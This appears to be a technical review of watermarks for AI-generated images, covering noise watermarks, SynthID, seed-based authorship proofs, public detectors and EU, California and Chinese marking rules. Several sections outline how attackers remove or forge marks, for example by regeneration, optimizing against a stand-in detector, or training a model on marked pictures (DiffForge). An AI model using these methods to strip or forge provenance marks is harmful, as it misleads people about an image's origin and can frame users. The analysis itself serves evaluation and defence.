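When the models differed and the forger reused the noise, the angle test reached at least 0.997 in 46 of the 48 combinations of scheme and models. For identical models, the paper's text gives more favourable results than its tables. One passage reports values above 0.990 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the highest value with reused noise was 0.983. Another gives minimums of about 0.955 and 0.928 for the two tests, which are correct for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not for Stable Diffusion 3.

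The covariance test seems to add little. When both models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, averaging cosine similarity over patches gave an AUC of 0.954 for Tree-Ring and 0.976 for Gaussian Shading, nearly the same as the angle test.

When the forger and the provider used the same model, more optimization made forgeries harder to recognize. For Tree-Ring, the covariance test's AUC fell from 0.978 early in the run to 0.905 at the end, and the run was only two-thirds as long as Müller's. Lee, Zhang and colleagues consider identical models less realistic, but the weights of several of their target models are public, so a provider that uses one of them has to expect forgers to use it too.

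### How many forgeries would the tests catch?

AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a provider has to choose one that rarely rejects genuine images. If the scores of forged and genuine images follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.955 catches 53% of forgeries while wrongly rejecting 1% of genuine images. If the provider can accept wrongly rejecting only 0.1% of genuine images, the detector catches 24% of forgeries. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 catches 13% of forgeries at the 1% rate and 3% at the 0.1% rate.

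Even an AUC of 1.000 is a poor measure of very rare errors. If a test wrongly rejects none of 1,000 genuine images, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. The paper plots performance at low error rates for only one pair of models, and only for the covariance test.

Edited images are a bigger problem. Lee, Zhang and colleagues report that most genuine images remained similar to the original noise after 14 kinds of distortion, but they give no AUC for distinguishing edited images from forgeries. Chen and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 allow a rough comparison. At an angle of $\theta$ degrees, a fraction $1-\theta/180$ of the signs are correct, so the 66.2% they measured after common distortions corresponds to about 61 degrees. A forgery made with the same model is at about 43 degrees, closer to the original than the average distorted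 image, while one made with Stable Diffusion 3 is slightly farther, at about 68 degrees.

A threshold lenient enough to accept most edited images would therefore also accept most forgeries made with the provider's model. With a stricter threshold, users could disown images they did generate by degrading them until they looked forged. Lee, Zhang and colleagues reject mean squared error as a test because its values for edited images and forgeries overlap. If the arrays have constant length, as their argument for the angle test assumes, mean squared error and the angle carry the same information.

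None of the attackers in these experiments optimized against the tests. The paper discusses an adaptive attack that would first remove the mark and then write an estimate of it back into the image. It leaves this attack out of the comparison because the attack takes a lot of resources and damages the image, and it says its tests would probably catch it. An attacker could also include the angle in their objective, estimating it with several proxies, and nobody has shown how well the tests would work against that.

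### Which noise can the provider reproduce?

Lee, Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider stores nothing about individual images, yet their tests compare the recovered noise with the original. Whether a provider can reproduce that noise depends on the scheme:

- WIND can recreate every array from its number and a secret, so it already has what the tests need.
- Gaussian Shading can recreate the signs once it has identified the key and message, but not the sizes of the numbers, which it draws at random. Counting the matching signs gives a good estimate of the angle.
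- Tree-Ring fixes only about 2% of the noise. The provider would need a record of how it generated the rest.

Storing seeds takes much less space than storing whole arrays. Eight-byte seeds for a billion images take up only eight gigabytes. Finding the right seed for a suspicious image is harder, although a mark that identifies a user narrows the search to that user's requests.

### Why the PRC watermark is harder to forge

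The PRC watermark resisted reused noise unless the proxy and target were the same model. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy, Lee, Zhang and colleagues forged it on 97% of images from that model but on at most 2.4% from the other four. With Stable Diffusion 3 as the proxy, they succeeded on 95% of its own images, 12% from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and less than 3% from the rest. (The paper's text gives 53% instead of 95%, apparently by mistake.)

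The measured errors fit the explanation that the PRC detector needs about 67% correct signs. If PRC noise has the same errors as Gaussian Shading noise, a forger using Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets about 76% of the signs right against the same model, but only 62% against Stable Diffusion XL.

Zhang and colleagues' optimized forgeries showed that a closely related proxy is also enough. Lee, Zhang and colleagues tested only reused noise. Their tests of the recovered noise still gave some protection against identical models. The angle test had an AUC of 0.977 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.931 on Stable Diffusion 3, while the covariance test had AUCs of 0.951 and 0.700, respectively.

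### Tying the mark to the picture's content

A forger usually wants the mark on a picture that looks nothing like the original. Arabi, Witter and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, make the noise depend on what the picture shows, so that a mark copied from a diving cat should fail on a moon landing. The provider proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a trial image and let a captioning model describe it.
2. Convert the caption into a vector whose direction represents its meaning.
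3. For each of 1,024 patches of noise, record on which side of seven secret planes the vector lies.
4. Use these seven bits, the patch number and a secret to seed the random numbers in the patch.
5. Generate the final image from the combined patches.

The detector captions the image under examination, computes the patches that this caption should produce and compares them with the recovered noise. It needs no database of past images. If the old and new caption vectors are $\theta$ degrees apart, each patch has a probability of

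$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180}\right)^7$$

of having the same seed. Many patches together make the threshold sharp. In theory, a detector with a cut-off at 55 degrees accepts 99.8% of images at 50 degrees but only 5.3% at 60.

That cut-off corresponds to 79 matching patches, but the experiments required only 12. By the same formula, a threshold of 12 accepts about half of images whose caption vectors are 85 degrees apart, an angle at which the captions have almost nothing in common. Pasting a cat into an image turned the caption vector by an average of 71 degrees, which would still leave about 30 matching patches.

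Arabi and colleagues tested a forger who has the provider's own model and reuses a marked picture's noise with an unrelated prompt. SEAL scored an AUC of 0.708, where 0.5 is guessing, while Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and WIND scored 0.000. SEAL is clearly better than the others but far from reliable. The forgery version of the blank-image attack, which copies a marked picture's latent onto a photograph, failed on all 100 images they tried. They warn that it might work better on a photograph whose meaning is close to the marked picture's. A forger who wants to discredit a real photograph could arrange this by asking the provider for an image of the same scene.

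SEAL is better at finding local edits. Each patch has only 128 valid versions, so a provider that knows the secret can try them all and look for clusters of patches that match none. This raised the AUC for detecting pasted objects from 0.551 to 0.982. However, tying the mark to the content makes it easier to remove, as Arabi and colleagues acknowledge, and requires the provider to generate every image twice.

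An attacker can change an image's meaning while still satisfying SEAL's content check (Gao, Li and colleagues, *Breaking Semantic-Aware Watermarks via LLM-Guided Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection*, 2026).

A more detailed description of the content would leave less room for such changes but make the mark more fragile. *MetaSeal* (2025) examines this trade-off for a watermark that carries a cryptographically signed description as a QR code. A short description that names only the main object may also fit other pictures of that object. A longer one needs a denser code (for example, 85 × 85 squares instead of 53 × 53), which is harder to read after ordinary edits. The signature proves that nobody has altered the description, but someone still has to decide whether it fits the picture.

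### Proving knowledge of the seed

Creators can also support a claim to an image by showing that they know its seed. Goren, Katzir and colleagues (2025), in *NoisePrints*, found that a finished image's latent still resembles its initial noise, even without inversion. The creator keeps the seed $s$ secret and later gives it to a verifier, who computes

$$\phi(x,s)=\frac{\langle\mathcal E(x),\,\varepsilon(h(s))\rangle}{\|\mathcal E(x)\|\,\|\varepsilon(h(s))\|}$$

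Here $\mathcal E(x)$ is the image's latent, $h$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\varepsilon(h(s))$ is the noise that the hashed seed produces. The verifier needs the autoencoder but not the diffusion model. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the average score was 0.48. The threshold was 0.10, which an unrelated seed reaches with probability $2^{-128}$.

Nobody can realistically find a matching seed for a fixed image, whether by guessing or by optimization. An attacker could optimize an array of noise to match the image, but would then have to find a seed whose hash produces that array. However, an attacker can choose a seed first and then adjust the image until it matches. To reach the threshold, the latent has to move by only about 10% of its length for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and by less than 3% for FLUX.1.

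Goren and colleagues propose a dispute procedure in which each claimant submits an image and a seed, and each seed must match both images. If the forger has only added their own signal, the real creator's seed matches both images, but the forger's seed does not match the original. If the forger has also removed the creator's signal from the altered copy, neither claimant passes and the dispute stays unresolved. Because a real photograph has no original seed that could be used to contest a false claim, Goren and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for telling real images from generated ones.

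Revealing a seed would let others use it to remove the signal or make the same claim. With a zero-knowledge proof, the creator can convince the verifier that they know a matching seed without revealing it. The creator can also include their name in the hash input, which ties the proof to them.

*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) computes the seed without secrets, by hashing the author's public identity, the prompt, the model settings and some random bits. To settle a claim, an adjudicator regenerates the author's image from this information and compares its latent with that of the disputed image. The claim succeeds if the probability that a random seed would match at least as closely is at most $p_r$, for example $2^{-50}$.

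They prove that a forger who tries $Q$ inputs to the hash function succeeds with a probability of at most

$$Q\cdot p_r+\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p_r=2^{-50}$, a forger who makes a billion attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. The proof covers forgers who optimize their prompts and settings, because even a small change to either produces an unrelated seed. It assumes that no efficient method can steer the hash function's output. It also treats the disputed image as fixed, so it does not rule out a forger adjusting a copy of that image to resemble one the forger generated.

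The procedure also departs from the proof, which concerns how often random seeds produce images as similar to the disputed image as the claimant's is. The adjudicator instead compares random images with the claimant's regenerated image. The similarity score is a plain product of the two latents, so it grows with the size of their values. A disputed image with unusually large values could therefore score high against many images from the claimant's prompt, and the adjudicator would underestimate how easily a random seed could match it. Normalizing the score, as *NoisePrints* does, would remove this effect.

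No one can measure a probability of $2^{-50}$ directly, so Lee, Fang and Chang fit a curve to a few thousand scores and extrapolate. They checked the fit only down to $2^{-17}$, or about one in 131,000. At that level the estimate was sometimes too low by a factor of almost four, but the safety margin they add was enough to correct this.

Ordinary edits and mild regeneration rarely defeated the method. In 48 settings with 100 prompts each, the adjudicator rejected only one genuine claim, after very strong JPEG compression. Regeneration at Zhao and colleagues' recommended settings never prevented a claim. The method has no hidden pattern to erase, so an attacker has to change the picture itself to defeat it.

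Both seed-based methods can support a creator's claim to an image, but neither identifies an unknown image unless its creator reveals the seed. Someone passing off a generated picture as a photograph has no reason to reveal it.

A provider could still use the same idea to protect users from false attribution. By recording the seed, prompt and settings of each request, it could regenerate Alice's picture and see that she asked for a diving cat. At about 300 bytes per request, records for a billion images would take up around 300 gigabytes. In a related approach, *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) protects the generation information with a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the secret key can produce, so that the provider can recover the original image as evidence. To regenerate old images, the provider would have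 to keep old model versions, and a record of every prompt is sensitive personal data. Alice would also have to trust that the records are complete.

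## Do the laboratory results apply to systems in use?

The laboratory results apply most directly to hosted services that run a public diffusion model or a lightly modified one. They are much weaker evidence about Google's SynthID, the largest watermarking system in use. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao mark generated media with it. For images, a separate network adds the SynthID watermark to the finished picture, so there is no marked noise for an attacker to optimize. People who run a generator on their own computers draw the noise themselves, so they can leave out a noise watermark.

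### What the tests covered

Nearly all the experiments used generators with public weights: several versions of Stable Diffusion, including XL and 3, PixArt-Σ, and FLUX.1. These models came out between 2022 and 2024, but researchers still use them. Lee and Chang tested their 2026 scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, and *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used the same two models and FLUX.1.

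Many tests used 100 to 1,000 images per setting, each 512 × 512 pixels. Samples this small can show that an attack usually works, but not that a defence fails rarely enough for a service with billions of images.

The figures for how much attacks damage pictures are also less reliable than they look, because attack papers mostly use automatic scores. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the published account of Google's image watermark, compared such scores with 10,000 human ratings for each of several watermarks and found little correlation. Two of the watermarks did well on the automatic scores even though people often noticed flaws. An attack with a good LPIPS or PSNR could likewise leave visible flaws, particularly small ones.

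### Larger images and newer models

Larger images start from more noise values, which makes a faint mark easier to detect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 starts from 262,144 values, so Gaussian Shading could store 1,024 copies of each bit of a 256-bit message. By the majority-vote formula, a provider with 100,000 users would need about 50.9% of the signs to be correct, compared with 53.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which starts from 16,384 values.

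A larger noise array should make the mark harder to remove by regeneration. The attacker would have to reduce the correlation between the recovered and original noise to about 0.03, compared with about 0.11 in the smaller array. But the larger array also helps a forger, who could succeed with a poorer copy of the noise than the smaller array would require.

Storing more copies of each bit helps little against an attacker who optimizes the picture until the recovered signs are no better than chance. Müller and colleagues tested Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1 with 256 copies of each bit, and their attack removed the watermark from every image. Larger pictures take more computation to optimize because each step processes more numbers. An attacker can avoid some of that computation by shrinking the picture first, if a smaller version suits their purpose.

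Newer models affect forgery more than removal. If a provider keeps its weights private and trains its own autoencoder, a forger has to use a poorly matched proxy model. The best available evidence on this situation comes from attacks on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. Tree-Ring and the PRC watermark were much harder to forge on some of these models, while Gaussian Shading remained easy to forge. Removal by regeneration doesn't need a closely matched model, only one that can rebuild the image well, so better public models should make removal less damaging to the image.

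The tests don't apply to some newer generator designs. Liu and colleagues describe generators without an autoencoder as an open challenge. An attack that only compares autoencoder latents would need a different target for these generators. Generators that build a picture piece by piece, as language models build text, have no initial noise array to hold the watermark.

### Samplers with only a few steps

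Few-step samplers produce an image in perhaps one to eight steps instead of fifty. They probably weaken noise watermarks, because DDIM inversion depends on the network's prediction hardly changing from one step to the next. Each step of a four-step sampler covers more than ten times as much of the path as a step of a fifty-step sampler, so the recovered noise is likely to be less accurate. Some few-step samplers also add fresh noise between steps, which the provider cannot reverse.

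When the provider estimates the initial noise less accurately, it recovers less of the watermark, so an attacker has less to remove. If the provider loosens its detection threshold to compensate, it also accepts poorer forgeries. Using fewer inversion steps would reduce the computation needed for the attacker's optimization as well.

The closest evidence comes from Müller and colleagues, who tested the DPM sampler and found that it weakened both their forgery attack and the provider's own detection. That result supports the general concern about changing samplers, but it doesn't measure how a noise watermark performs in a model built for one or four steps.

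### What the large providers use

Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos with SynthID since 2023, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). Google also used to put a visible mark on its images. Users may now remove that mark, as *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August, but the invisible SynthID mark stays.

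OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the watermark as a "pixel-level signal" that accompanies signed metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The metadata can hold more information than the watermark, which is meant to survive screenshots. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names Apple as the next company whose marks Google's detector will read.

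Meta uses a different invisible watermark, Content Seal, in every picture from its Muse Image generator, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Meta also publishes a family of open-source watermarks called Meta Seal, which includes marks added after generation, but that does not establish how Content Seal works.

None of these providers is known to use a noise watermark. Published descriptions rule it out as the main mark for images from Google and OpenAI. Whether Meta uses one is an open question, and other companies, such as Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, may have made different choices. Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Imperceptible but Forgeable* that noise watermarks had not yet reached practical use.

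### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID for images consists of two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder $f$ takes a finished image $x$ and returns a nearly identical one with the mark. The decoder $g$ examines an image and decides whether the mark is there. During training, Google applies random edits $\tau$, such as compression or cropping, before the decoder sees the image. As Gowal and colleagues formulate it, the networks should minimize

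$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 means marked and −1 unmarked. The condition on the right limits the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked image to $\varepsilon$. A larger limit would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

The system can also embed a message, for instance to distinguish between models or customers. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, embeds 136 bits in a 512 × 512 image. Detecting the watermark and reading the message are separate tasks, so the decoder can recognize a marked image without recovering every bit.

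Google sets the threshold by comparing an image's score with scores from a large set of marked and unmarked examples. Gowal and colleagues prefer this to the coin-flip model because the bits a decoder reads from ordinary images often don't behave like fair coin flips. This problem affects Gaussian Shading less because decrypting the recovered signs with a random key scrambles any regular pattern in them.

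Gowal and colleagues considered marks embedded during generation, including noise watermarks, and decided against them for three practical reasons:

- Such a mark depends on the model and its version, so Google would have to run many detectors or train one that covers them all.
- Inversion is expensive, and Google expects to check images several orders of magnitude more often than it marks them.
- The mark can reduce the variety of a model's images, which is very difficult to test.

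They accept two disadvantages in return. SynthID alters every picture slightly, and adding it takes extra time after the image is finished.

In Google's own tests on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, SynthID-O found 99.98% of marked images when edit strength varied at random and 99.72% at the greatest strength. The best competitor found 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively. Google set the thresholds for an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on the strongest edits. Like SynthID-O, all the competitors add their marks after generation, so the test doesn't compare SynthID with Gaussian Shading or the PRC watermark.

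### Would the same attacks work on SynthID?

An attack that reverses the recovered noise should not affect SynthID, because SynthID's mark is unrelated to that noise. Regeneration is a more plausible threat. The proof by Zhao and colleagues applies here, because SynthID's limit on visible change keeps each marked picture close to its unmarked original. Enough added noise must therefore defeat any SynthID detector, but the proof doesn't establish whether the picture would still be good enough for the attacker's purpose.

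Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak regeneration, for example with small autoencoders. Their benchmark covers ordinary edits but not the strong diffusion-based regeneration that removed noise watermarks. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale.

Optimization could still work if the attacker had a copy of the decoder or a good stand-in for it. They would adjust the pixels until the copy or stand-in no longer detected the watermark, much as Lin and Juarez did with a classifier for Tree-Ring. Lee and Chang mention a popular open-source imitation of the SynthID detector called reverse-SynthID. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on how closely its results match the real detector's on deliberately altered images.

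### Forging a mark added after generation

A mark added to the finished picture instead of the noise can still be forged. DiffForge, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs neither access to the detector nor an unmarked version of any image. The attacker collects pictures with the same mark and trains a diffusion model on them, so the model learns to reproduce the mark along with the pictures. The attacker then inverts an ordinary photograph partway towards noise and has the trained model rebuild it with the mark.

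This works because the marks studied lie mostly in fine detail. Adding noise destroys that detail first, and the model restores it last. A short inversion therefore leaves the photograph's content largely intact while letting the model insert the mark. A noise watermark also affects the picture's layout, so a forger has to influence much more than fine detail.

DiffForge's forgeries passed open-source detectors in 96.38% of cases and the detector for Amazon's Titan image generator in more than 97%, the latter with a PSNR above 29 decibels. The Amazon result is stronger evidence because the researchers could not choose the detection threshold. For the open-source detectors, the success rate depends on the threshold they chose. The example in their paper is 26 matching bits out of 40, which about 4% of unmarked images would reach by chance.

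DiffForge needs a collection of pictures that carry the same message. If a provider gives each user a different message, framing a user requires many of that user's pictures, whereas the noise-watermark forgeries needed only one. Google also trains SynthID's encoder to tie each mark to the content of its picture, so a mark copied to another picture should fail. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a compact description of every generated image and accepting a mark only if the image matches a stored description. DiffForge's success against Amazon's watermark does not show whether it would get past these defences.

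### Who draws the noise?

A noise watermark can exist only if someone uses the secret key to draw the initial noise. In a hosted service, the provider does this, and the user doesn't choose or see the noise. To avoid the watermark, the user has to alter the finished picture or use another generator.

When a model's weights are open, the user's own software draws the noise. A developer could distribute software that draws marked noise, but users can replace that step with an ordinary random-number generator, and the resulting image has no mark to remove. Distributing the software would also give every user the means to create marked noise, which makes forgery easy unless each user has a separate key.

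A developer can instead build a mark into the model's weights, as Stable Signature does with the decoder. Users can still remove the mark by replacing that decoder with a compatible unmarked one, such as the decoder of an earlier public model. Gowal and colleagues also warn that removal becomes particularly easy once a watermark's encoder or decoder is public.

A hosted service that runs a public model falls between these cases. The provider controls the noise, but attackers can download the same model or a closely related one to use as a proxy.

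A provider that controls the sampling noise also needs to be able to trust the rest of its system. Liu and colleagues showed that a supplier can tamper with a model component so that watermarking appears to work normally but users who know about the tampering can evade detection.

### Improving an image by optimizing its noise

Some software optimizes the initial noise to improve a picture, for example to raise a scoring model's rating of how well the picture fits the prompt. Unconstrained changes to watermarked noise move it away from the key, even if the user has no interest in the watermark.

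A rough calculation gives an idea of how much change a mark can tolerate. Suppose that the optimization turns the noise by an angle $\theta_{\text{opt}}$ and inversion adds an unrelated error of $\theta_{\text{inv}}$. In an array this large, the total angle between the original and recovered noise follows from

$$\cos\theta_{\text{total}}\approx\cos\theta_{\text{opt}}\cdot\cos\theta_{\text{inv}}$$

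For unaltered images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, inversion recovers 85.6% of the noise signs correctly, which corresponds to an error of about 26 degrees. With that error, a provider searching 100,000 users could still attribute a typical Gaussian Shading image until optimization had turned the noise by about 83 degrees. The PRC watermark, which needs about 67% correct signs, would survive only up to about 55 degrees.

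Light optimization should therefore leave both the PRC and Tree-Ring watermarks readable in an unedited picture, while extensive optimization could erase the PRC watermark first. Later compression or cropping would reduce the amount of optimization the watermarks can withstand. Tree-Ring is harder to predict because its key occupies the low frequencies, which strongly influence layout, so a user who optimizes the layout may change them.

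These are estimates. The removal experiments cannot replace a direct test, because the attackers in them were trying to remove the watermark, whereas optimizing the noise for an image-quality score would change it in other directions.

A provider can improve its images without removing the watermark by generating several candidates from different marked arrays and keeping the best one. With Gaussian Shading or the PRC watermark, it can also keep the sign of every number in the array fixed and optimize only the sizes.

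A user who starts from a finished picture has less protection against erasing its watermark by accident. Many AI editing tools add noise to an image and rebuild it, as a regeneration attack does, so retouching a marked picture could remove the watermark if the tool changes enough of the image.

### Which detectors can the public use?

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in early October 2026, after more than a year of testing with journalists and researchers. Other public checkers cover fewer companies.

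| Checker | What it looks for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Website, with sign-in |
| Gemini, Google Search and Chrome | SynthID from Google's tools | Built into these products |
| OpenAI's verification tool | SynthID and C2PA metadata from OpenAI's tools | Website and programming interface |
| Meta's checker | Content Seal in Muse Image pictures | Public preview |

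The SynthID Detector accepts images, video and audio. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google confirmed that there is no other way to get access, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). For an image, the site returns only whether it found a mark. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site's terms set daily limits and forbid automated bulk checking. The site also keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

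Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the app combines the watermark check with Gemini's own reasoning about the image. The website is therefore a better choice for a user who wants only the detector's result.

OpenAI's tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs. Since July 2026, OpenAI has offered a programming interface that lets other organizations build the check into their own software. This is useful to newsrooms and social networks, but it also makes repeated queries easier to automate.

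In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's checker on 40 Muse Image pictures. It recognized every original but missed 55% of them after the journalists made a simple edit, cropping the pictures to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

Limits on queries protect against some attacks much better than others. Recovering a secret rotation, as Lee and Chang did, takes far more queries than a website with daily limits would allow. But an attacker who raises the strength of regeneration until the mark disappears, as in DRIFT, might need only a few. Google's stored fingerprints could expose such repeated queries if they also match slightly altered copies.

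## What do marking laws require of a watermark?

European Union law requires the marks on AI-generated images to withstand ordinary processing and deliberate attack, but only as far as this is technically feasible. California requires a hidden mark that is extremely hard to remove, with a similar feasibility limit. China requires a hidden label but doesn't say how durable it must be. Noise watermarks survive most ordinary processing but not a capable attacker, so whether a provider can rely on one depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret the feasibility limits.

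### The European rule and its dates

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

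The European Commission (2026) explained the four requirements in guidelines adopted on 20 July:

- Effective: the provider can detect its own marks, and people can use the result to tell generated content from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate under normal conditions for everything the system generates.
- Robust: detection stays accurate under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks".
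- Interoperable: detection works across different providers' systems, whichever marking technique each of them uses.

Legal robustness therefore includes resistance to an attacker. The guidelines are not binding, however, and William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure.

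Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a new Article 111(4) gave generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. That transition has ended, so the duty now covers both older and newer systems. The amendment didn't change what Article 50(2) requires of a mark. Providers don't have to go back and mark images generated before 2 August.

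### What the code of practice adds

The AI Act lets providers demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the four requirements into specific commitments. Signatories must mark images that can circulate online with at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also offer a detector, and test both the marks and the detector before releasing a generator and regularly afterwards.

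The code allows watermarks to be added during generation or to the finished image, so a noise watermark can serve as the second layer. In principle, a provider may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well as the two layers together. A noise watermark alone would have difficulty meeting that condition because it can be forged without the signing key that forging signed metadata would require.

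The code also encourages model developers to build in a watermark that companies using their models can adopt. This is harder with a noise watermark because it isn't part of the model's weights. A company that builds a service on FLUX would have to draw the marked noise itself, or use software that does so, and have access to a matching detector. The company remains responsible for compliance even if its supplier provides the software and the detector.

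Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, providers that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. The guidelines suggest comparing these measures with the code's, and say that these providers should expect more requests for information. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but the code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

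By 18 November 2026, 103 organizations had signed the code's section on marking and detection, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They included Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney, xAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, were not on the list. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) links Google's signing to its work on C2PA metadata and SynthID, which correspond to the code's two layers.

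### How California and China differ

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) applies to generators with more than one million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Where feasible and reasonable, it must also give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, directly or through a link.

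China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect in September 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The Measures encourage providers to add a watermark to the content itself but don't require one.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
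| Is a hidden mark required? | Yes; signatories to the code must use metadata and an invisible watermark | Yes | Yes, in the metadata; a watermark is optional |
| How durable must it be? | Robust to ordinary changes and attacks, as far as technically feasible | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible | No standard |
| Is removal forbidden? | Article 50 contains no general ban; signatories may not market removal tools | No general ban; from 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data | Yes, if malicious; the ban also covers forgery and tools for either purpose |

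A noise watermark can't satisfy the Chinese rule by itself, because the rule requires a label in the metadata. Tree-Ring falls short of California's requirements because it has too few distinguishable keys to give every image its own identifier. Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark can carry a number that points to a record with the other required details, but the provider must be able to read that number after someone has edited the image.

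California's durability standard concerns only removal, so a mark that is hard to remove but easy to copy could meet it. China forbids forging a label but doesn't require the label to resist forgery. Only the European code tells providers to test whether an attacker can copy a mark.

None of these rules requires a provider to name the user who requested an image. Under the European guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. A provider that wants to use its watermark for attribution therefore needs a separate justification under data protection law. California bars the provider's public detector from revealing personal information in a mark.

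If a provider gave up attribution, a Gaussian Shading mark would become slightly harder to remove and slightly easier to forge, because a provider that no longer searches many users can accept a slightly poorer match at the same false-positive rate. A forger could no longer frame a particular user but could still make a real photograph pass as generated.

### Ordinary processing

Under the code, signatories must ensure that their marks survive ordinary processing, as far as technically feasible. Such processing includes changes to pixel values, such as compression, filtering, added noise and screenshots; changes that move the pixels, such as mirroring, cropping, scaling and rotation; and physical copying, such as printing and scanning a picture or photographing a screen. The code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate.

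Noise watermarks generally survive changes to pixel values. Gaussian Shading's results under nine distortions are strong evidence that it meets this part of the requirement. The watermarks are less reliable when pixels move. Cropping and rescaling usually defeated RingID and the PRC decoder, but WIND's full search still found the watermark in most cropped or rotated images, which suggests that a detector can meet the requirement by searching across positions and angles. Mirroring should be easy to handle, because the detector only has to check a mirrored copy of the image as well.

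Physical copying is the largest gap in the evidence. The original tests of Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, the PRC watermark and WIND concentrate on digital edits. Printing a picture and photographing the print damages it in several ways at once, including blur, changed colours and a slight change of perspective, so a watermark that survives each digital edit separately may not survive this process.

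Watermarks added after generation can fail this part of the code too. In the Reuters test, Meta's checker missed 55% of pictures after cropping, which the code classes as ordinary processing. The result shows that a regulator could find such a weakness with a simple test. It doesn't show that Meta, which has signed the code, is breaking the European rule now, because Reuters ran the test before the rule took effect and Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, calls the checker a research demo.

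### Deliberate attack

The code lists "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks", which covers all the main attacks on noise watermarks. Its general rule requires marks and detectors to keep working under attack as far as technically feasible. The specific duty that follows is weaker, because signatories must ensure that their marks are robust to ordinary processing but need only ensure that someone assesses their robustness to attacks.

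A provider could reasonably argue that it has followed the code if it tests its noise watermark against latent optimization, finds that nearly every mark is removed, and documents that no established alternative does better. Testing only compression and cropping would not be enough to support that argument.

Signatories largely choose their own tests. They decide which attacks are plausible threats, may use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist, and do not have to involve outside experts. A provider could test only mild regeneration, which Tree-Ring survived almost perfectly in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, and report an excellent result. But a regulator would have good reason to reject that choice. Stronger regeneration takes seconds, uses public models and needs no key, so it is also a plausible threat to an online image service.

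The code judges the layers of marking together, so one can make up for weaknesses in another. This works well against accidents, such as a screenshot that discards the metadata but keeps the watermark. It doesn't work against someone trying to remove the marks, because an attacker who optimizes or regenerates a picture can save it as a new file without the original metadata, and the marking then depends on the watermark alone.

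Signed metadata gives more protection against forgery, but only when it is present. A forger can't produce the provider's signature, but they can distribute the forged picture without metadata, so that it looks like a genuine picture that lost its metadata in a screenshot. If the provider treated a missing signature as evidence of forgery, it would also have to reject every screenshot of a genuine picture.

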